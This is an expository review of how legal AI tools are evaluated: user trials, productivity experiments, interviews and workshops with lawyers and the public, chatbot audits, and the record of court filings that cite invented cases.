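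When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. In the transcripts, users often left out important symptoms and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. Participants simulated by a language model did better than the real ones. This is a reason for caution about the civil legal needs test, in which GPT-5 plays the person seeking help.

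The models in the Oxford trial, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms more carefully. But the result shows that a model can contain the necessary information and still fail to convey it to the person who needs it. The chatbots in the legal tests may fail in the same way with tenants or immigrants.

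In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used a code editor with Anthropic's models. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

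The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Evaluations that rely on staff estimates of time saved may therefore be unreliable, including those of many of the British justice projects that Sargeant reviewed. Choi's students judged GPT-4's effect more accurately, but their task was easier because they only had to say where it had helped more and where it had helped less.

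METR also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from these projects on its own. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation. A benchmark that relies on such tests, as SWE-bench does, would have counted the passing code as a success.

In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, which suggested that AI now saved programmers time. Those who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit because many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some did not take part, and others did not submit the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. The 19% slowdown in the first trial therefore describes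 early 2025, and experiments of this design become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

### From trials to practice

None of the legal trials tested practising lawyers on their own clients' work. Students are cheaper, and Choi and colleagues estimate that a much larger version of their trial would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Worledge and colleagues point out that the Los Angeles court is considering giving this review to clerks, a job that law graduates often take. The results may not hold for senior lawyers. GPT-4 helped weaker students most in Choi's trial, and experienced people have less room to improve. But they are also better able to notice a subtle error, so it is hard to say whether AI would help them less overall.

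The tasks were also short. Choi's four assignments took less than eight hours in total on average, the Minnesota experiment with Gemini took three hours, and the Los Angeles trial took four. No client changed their mind, and nobody lost a case because of a mistake. Schwarcz considers the long-term effect on lawyers' skills the biggest risk, but his trial covered one afternoon's work and can't measure that effect.

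These experiments nevertheless meet much of the demand for evaluation in context, and they produce quantitative results. The Los Angeles trial measured accuracy, a general metric, but the court helped decide what counted as correct, which errors were serious and what the reviewers would see. Evaluation in context does not always make a system look worse. The summaries in Nielsen's trial and the medical chatbots had disappointing results, but the newer legal tools helped their users, and students using the Default Assistant did better on most requirements than students or the assistant working alone.

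Trials are slow, however. Nielsen and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and published in 2024. The article on o1-preview appeared in 2026, long after OpenAI had replaced that model. Midwest Frontier AI notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro was out of date before the Minnesota results appeared, but argues that findings about how people respond to AI stay useful for longer than findings about what a model can't do. That is only partly true, because how people respond depends on how good the model is. Choi and colleagues cite work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggesting that people pay less attention as AI gets better. Users of a more accurate assistant might therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though it would make fewer.

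The Los Angeles team's 168 labelled cases are in effect a small benchmark for one kind of work in one court. The team could use them to retest part of its result with a new model in a day. But the court would have to recruit people again to find out whether reviewers would still notice the model's mistakes.

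## Interviews, workshops and observation of legal AI in use

An experiment can only measure outcomes that its designers thought of in advance. The Los Angeles team knew what to count because the court's judges and attorneys had first explained how they check a debt claim. Qualitative assessment makes such conversations more systematic. Researchers interview people, hold workshops or watch people work, then describe what those people need and where a system fails them. Kelsall and colleagues wanted much more qualitative assessment in legal research.

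### From a remark to a criterion

A qualitative study usually goes through six steps:

1. Choose a setting and identify the people a system would affect there, including those who would never use it themselves.
2. Collect real cases from that setting, such as questions people have asked or files they have handled.
3. Interview people about the cases, or watch them at work.
4. Code the material, which means attaching short labels to passages in the transcripts and notes.
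5. Check the coding, usually by having a second person go through the same passages.
6. Group the labels into themes, and turn the themes into criteria for judging a system.

Coding is probably the least familiar of these. In an invented interview about the registry's tool for flagging defective filings, a clerk says, "I end up opening the file anyway, because it never tells me which page." One researcher labels the remark "rechecks the flag" and another labels it "no page reference". After hearing similar complaints from other clerks, the researchers group both labels under "cost of checking" and write a criterion that every flag must name the page where the defect appears. Anyone can now count the flags that meet this criterion, a measure nobody would have thought of from the F1 score.

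*Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (Guan, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers check such labels. The team watched Chinese legal practitioners search for earlier court decisions while thinking aloud, and then interviewed them. Three researchers each coded a different part of the material and drew up their own list of labels. They merged the lists, tested the merged list on transcripts they had not yet seen, and kept revising it until no new labels appeared. Using unseen transcripts guards against a list that fits only the material it came from, much as a separate test set guards against a model that fits only its training data.

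### How lawyers describe their own work

The practitioners in the Chinese study moved back and forth between choosing search terms, reading possible precedents and writing up the useful ones. Choosing the terms was hard. One lawyer researching disputes over year-end bonuses, for example, had to search again for "annual performance bonus" because some judges use that phrase for the same thing. A benchmark that supplied the query and scored only the list of results would not measure this difficulty.

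Junior lawyers usually write the finished report, which also has several kinds of reader. Senior lawyers use it to decide how to proceed, clients receive cases selected for them, and judges get a simpler version. Guan and colleagues had only five participants, most of them junior lawyers, chosen because junior lawyers do most of the searching. What the study found about clients and judges is therefore second-hand.

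In the United States, public defenders represent people accused of crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator. The team began by asking about legal research, because the literature on legal AI concentrates on it. Early interviewees said research was only part of their job, so the team rewrote its questions. Interviews have an advantage over fixed tests here, because a person can point out that a question is wrong instead of just answering it, as a model would.

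The revised interviews covered five areas of work: investigating evidence, legal research and writing, communicating with clients, appearing in court, and planning the defence. Sixteen of the 17 lawyers were eager for AI to help with evidence. One described prosecutors handing over 12 hours of video, perhaps ten of which had nothing to do with the crime. Another had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. The lawyers wanted AI to produce searchable transcripts, or to find the moment in a recording when an officer reads suspects their rights. They saw narrower uses for it in research and in rewriting letters in plain language, and the least use in court and in planning the defence. A benchmark of written legal questions would not cover the help with evidence that these lawyers most wanted.

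The interviewees' interest in these tools doesn't show that the tools work, and 59% of the interviewees had never used AI professionally. Checking AI output could also take up much of the time saved. Cheong and colleagues point out that a lawyer might check the citations in a motion in two hours, but checking whether AI has flagged the right events in 200 hours of video would take far longer. Some interviewees would search an AI transcript for a keyword and then play the original recording at that point to confirm the match. In the terms of the registry example, this protects precision but not recall, because it can't reveal passages the search missed. A missed passage could be the evidence that clears a client.

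The interviews also revealed obstacles unrelated to accuracy. Prosecutors sometimes share unredacted evidence only under an order that forbids lawyers from putting it into an AI system. Lawyers can't use even a perfectly accurate transcription tool on those files unless the order changes.

### What a small sample can show

Seventeen people is a small sample, and the team struggled to recruit them. It wrote to more than 150 lawyers individually, but the university's rules prohibited paying government employees, and only one federal office arranged interviews. Researchers usually defend such small samples by citing saturation, the point at which further interviews stop changing the overall findings. Cheong and colleagues judged that they had reached it by about the tenth participant.

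Simple probability supports part of this defence, because a small sample is likely to reveal common needs, though it can easily miss rare ones. If a third of public defenders have a certain need, the chance that none of 17 chosen at random has it is (2/3)¹⁷, or about 0.1%. If only one in ten has it, the chance is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. With five participants, as in the Chinese study, the two chances are about 13% and 59%.

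Interviews are also a poor way to measure how common a need is. Even in a random sample, 16 out of 17 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to nearly 100%. These participants volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in AI, and six were now law professors. The interviews are good evidence that evidence review is a serious burden, but not that 94% of public defenders want AI to help with it.

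At least two researchers coded each transcript and settled their differences by discussion, so the team considered an agreement statistic unnecessary. This is reasonable for a list of themes, because a theme that only one coder noticed may still be important. It is less satisfactory for counts such as 16 out of 17, because readers can't tell how often the coders first disagreed about whom to include.

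### When a chatbot should give legal advice

The same lead researcher had earlier studied questions from the public. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held seven online workshops in August 2023 with 20 experts: 12 practising attorneys, four law teachers, three students and a researcher. The team collected 33 realistic questions and showed each group 20 of them, along with seven ways a chatbot might respond. Each expert chose two to four questions, picked or wrote a suitable response to each, and noted what had influenced the choice. The group then discussed their reasons for about half an hour.

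The researchers sorted the reasons into four dimensions: the user, the question, the abilities of the AI system, and the effects on the user and others. They report 25 factors, although the numbers they give for the four dimensions add up to 24. Some factors concern the content of an answer, such as whether it fits the user's location and income. Others can't be measured by scoring the answer's text. For example, a conversation with a lawyer is normally privileged, so a court can't force its disclosure, but a chatbot company may have to hand over a user's messages under a subpoena. A user could therefore get a correct answer but leave a written confession that prosecutors can obtain.

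Most of the experts thought a chatbot should give legal information but not legal opinions. In their view, it may explain that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but should not decide whether a particular person broke that law by falling asleep in a parked car after drinking. It should also avoid recommending actions, predicting who will win, and weighing costs against benefits. In the IRAC method, it would identify the issue and state the rule but leave the application and conclusion to a lawyer. A chatbot that followed this advice would do badly on any legal benchmark that gives credit for applying a rule to the facts.

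Some experts opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions, while others wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Experts who used AI more often were significantly more open to detailed, personal answers. The group's judgements therefore partly reflected its members' own experience with AI, and a group recruited today might be more permissive.

Qualitative findings can go out of date as models change, but this is not a problem for most of the factors Cheong and colleagues list. They expected the factors about AI's abilities, such as its accuracy, to change quickly, but only five factors were of this kind. A user's location or immigration status will matter however good the models become.

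The workshops had a different gap, as nobody who might need the advice took part. Lawyers know the dangers of bad advice better than their clients do, but they also earn their living by advising people. OpenAI, which funded the workshops, has the opposite interest, though nothing in the results appears to favour it. The 33 questions are published, so others can repeat the exercise, and doing so with tenants or debtors would answer these objections better than any disclosure statement.

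### What members of the public do with chatbots

Hagan (2024), in *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, sought the public's views as a counterweight to those of lawyers, officials and regulators. In interviews and design sessions, members of the public considered legal problems such as an eviction notice, explained whether and how they would use AI to deal with them, and compared simple and complex designs for an AI tool. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* describes related interviews, some of them in courthouses, in which researchers watch people use a chatbot on a fictional legal problem. The researchers ask for opinions both in the abstract and after the attempt, which separates people's expectations of a tool from their experience of using it.

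A fictional eviction is still much less frightening than a real one, and plans for the future are even further from real experience. The Legal Services Board's *AI in Legal Services* (2026) used workshops, an online community and a survey to explore how consumers might respond to AI over the next 5 to 15 years. People strongly supported AI's potential to improve access to justice and expected clear consumer protection. These findings can help a regulator write rules, but they are little evidence of what people type when a bailiff is at the door.

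JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people that the British law reform charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The researchers asked these people to share their conversations, and 77 did.

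Many users had asked chatbots about their rights, as benchmark writers would expect. They had also asked for help making a complaint sound friendlier, understanding an email from their own lawyer, and judging whether a solicitor had done a proper job. One person who had heard from a bailiff about council tax on a former home wanted "a script for me to say on the phone". Others described feeling powerless and looked for reassurance. The experts in the 2023 workshops would have wanted the chatbot to refuse some of the help these users found most practical.

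JUSTICE mentions evidence that training chatbots to be warm and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and to reinforce false beliefs. If so, a benchmark of calmly worded questions may overestimate the quality of the advice upset people receive.

People chose which conversations to share, so the 77 are not a representative sample even of the 233, and embarrassing or incriminating ones are probably missing. The researchers have not yet assessed the replies or tracked how people used them, though they plan to interview participants again. The survey itself provides stronger evidence. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on a chatbot alone, and JUSTICE concludes that chatbots supplement other help rather than replace it. That conclusion may be too simple, since 33.9% of chatbot users had consulted a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of other people with disputes. Chatbot users were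 also younger, and their disputes may have differed, so the figures can't show whether a chatbot replaced a solicitor.

### Four attorneys and 26,910 answers

Reading conversations closely takes a lot of time, which is the most common objection to qualitative work. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal practice into scripted conversations and ran them on 23 chatbots, which produced 26,910 answers. Labelling these by hand would have taken an estimated total of almost 31 weeks of full-time work, so the study used a language model instead, after comparing its labels with those of two researchers on 102 answers. The model classed 58.4% of the answers as advice that courts reserve for lawyers.

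That figure measures what the chatbots did, not the quality of their advice. Four attorneys each read ten conversations to assess that quality, and each received $100. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to expert review when the sample is small and well chosen.

One attorney, who handles personal injury claims, noticed that chatbots did not ask people about brain or nerve injuries after a car accident. In this attorney's experience, clients concentrate on broken bones. A foreclosure lawyer objected to chatbots that explained how to stop the forced sale of a house without first asking about the owner's finances. An owner who can't afford the house may do better to use the delay to sell it for a higher price. The chatbots answered the question the person asked, which in some cases was the wrong one. A rubric that scored only the answer to that question would have given them credit.

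An immigration lawyer had the reverse complaint, that a chatbot had asked about arrests and overstayed visas. A lawyer needs to ask such questions too, but the client's answers to a lawyer are confidential. The chatbot must either advise without the facts or collect them without legal protection, and better wording can't resolve this conflict. The complaint concerned a single conversation, but the researchers then searched the rest by computer and found six more models that asked whether the user or a relative had been deported before. An expert can notice a fault in one conversation and researchers can then use a program to measure how widespread it is, which answers much of the objection to small samples.

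The audit is weaker evidence about real use. The user's three messages were fixed in advance, so even a chatbot's good questions went unanswered. The attorneys also saw the researchers' rubric and labels before giving their opinions. Lawyers have a stake in being the only ones who can give legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots* cites research showing that lawyers complain about unlicensed practice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few cases of serious harm to consumers in a year.

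The attorneys' stake matters more for judging whether a chatbot's advice is too dangerous to allow than for findings anyone can check by reading a conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked about head injuries. That broader judgement depends on what the person would have done otherwise, and the attorneys did not compare the chatbots with a hurried lawyer or with no help at all.

Companies withdraw some commercial models within months, so researchers cannot return to them to check a result. The audit therefore used open models, whose files remain available for download, to study how chatbot behaviour changed over time. Newer models gave legal advice significantly more often. They also referred people to lawyers less often, but that trend was not statistically significant. Keeping old models available is a good remedy for researchers, but it does not cover the commercial chatbots that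 most people use.

### Turning findings into a test

The Stanford Legal Design Lab has tried to use interviews to build a test of legal answers. Its researchers asked legal-aid lawyers, hotline staff and court help-centre staff what makes an answer good, and drafted a list of criteria. They then had professionals rate AI answers to real people's questions while explaining their ratings aloud. The explanations help the team revise criteria that raters understand differently. The researchers wait until after this step to ask which criteria a program could check safely.

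One of the resulting Stanford Legal Design Lab criteria is "Actionable Steps", which means that an answer should list specific things a person can do to resolve the problem. The experts in the 2023 workshops mostly wanted chatbots to avoid recommending particular steps. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because listing options is not quite the same as recommending one. But the choice of experts probably matters too, since hotline staff routinely help people who have no lawyer and for whom "consult an attorney" is often useless advice.

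Two careful studies of the same question can produce criteria that would rank the same chatbots differently. This is the objection of weak comparability. Researchers can partly address it by marking one set of answers against both sets of written criteria to see exactly where the marks differ, but someone still has to decide which criteria to use.

Journalists also disagreed about whether they needed a common test. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) invited 23 people, most of them from news organisations and universities, to a one-day workshop. Small groups discussed six uses of AI, such as summarising, and six values, such as transparency. Researchers took notes instead of recording, so that participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules.

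The participants found it hard to turn their judgement into general metrics. Length and appeal matter in a summary for readers, but bias and the naming of sources matter more in one that a reporter uses to research a story. Some participants wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, but many preferred a "cookbook" that each newsroom could adapt.

Li and colleagues built a prototype of the cookbook from three published investigations. Each example contains the reporters' data, a task, instructions for the model, metrics and working code. A newsroom can replace any of these with its own. The code measures accuracy by comparing a model's output with the reporters' labels. One example also checks how the model handles entries the reporters had marked "unsure". Designers of legal datasets could use the same simple method to include human uncertainty in a test.

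If two newsrooms each adapt the data and metrics, they can no longer compare their scores. A newsroom choosing a tool for itself may not care, but a regulator or a buyer comparing many products would. Data was a bigger obstacle, because several organisations were willing to share internal material for research but none would let the team publish it in a benchmark, and law firms have even stronger reasons to refuse. All three of the team's examples therefore come from finished stories.

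### Pilots in legal offices

A pilot, in which an office tries a tool on its own work, should reveal problems that interviews and scripted conversations miss. Published evidence from legal pilots is still thin. In 2025, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim reported on a field study of generative AI in legal aid and set out 100 use cases. The list can help an office decide what to try first, but the office still has to find out whether a particular tool works for its own clients. Three of the public defenders whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed already used commercial tools to review evidence. One said a tool had saved two hours by showing where to look in a recording, but nobody had measured how much it missed.

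Hagan's *Why Legal Help AI R+D Gets Stuck* describes prototypes that do well in demonstrations but "fall apart when real users arrive". Tools built for one organisation often need rebuilding before another can use them. Hagan bases these impressions on conversations and experience, not a count of projects, and uses them to argue for shared infrastructure. But they fit what Hagan's own lab, the Stanford Legal Design Lab (2026), reported about its latest prototypes, including one that spots defects in eviction notices. They were not ready for the public that summer, and the lab was planning controlled pilots inside legal teams instead.

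Even a successful pilot may not show whether clients end up better off. *Auditing Chatbots* cites research by Or Cohen-Sasson that links using AI to draft court documents to worse outcomes for the people who file them. Outcomes are closer to what matters than any score, but this link does not show that AI made them worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, perhaps because no lawyer would take them on. A fair comparison would need similar cases with and without AI, or a court willing to offer AI help at random.

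### The record of invented citations

The best-known evidence from real use comes from court filings that cite nonexistent cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of these filings. It held 1,345 entries by April 2026, according to Cheong and colleagues. Stanford HAI gave a figure of more than 1,700 in July, and *Auditing Chatbots* reports 2,199 by mid-October.

The record shows that the problem is real and widespread. Those caught in the April total included 803 people without lawyers, 509 attorneys and 16 judges. But the database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it has no denominator and its numerator is incomplete. It lists only the inventions that courts noticed, and so leaves out those that a lawyer removed before filing or that nobody checked because the case settled.

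Nobody knows the denominator, the number of filings prepared with AI, so the database can't show whether attorneys or people without lawyers have the higher rate. If, hypothetically, people without lawyers had filed 80,000 AI-assisted documents and attorneys 20,000, the April counts would give them a rate of about 1% and attorneys 2.5%. If the totals were reversed, the rates would be about 4% and 0.6%.

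Its growth, by 854 in about six months, is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the tools got worse, that many more people used them, or that opponents and judges had learned to check. The total could have risen even if the tools became more accurate, as long as their use grew faster than their error rate fell.

The database also directs attention to fabricated citations, which are the easiest fault to prove because anyone can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. One public defender described a subtler problem with commercial research products, which cited real cases for principles that the cases did not support. A lawyer has to read the case to find that error. If a chatbot does not ask about a head injury, the court file will not show the omission.

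A court could estimate how often filings contain invented citations by drawing filings at random and checking every citation. If 10 of 1,000 filings contained an invented citation, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. To find the rate for filings prepared with AI, the court would also have to know which filings those were. Some judges now require people to disclose their use of AI, which could in principle identify them. But one of the public defenders considered such orders "vague and unenforceable", because nobody can agree whether generative AI includes spelling correction.
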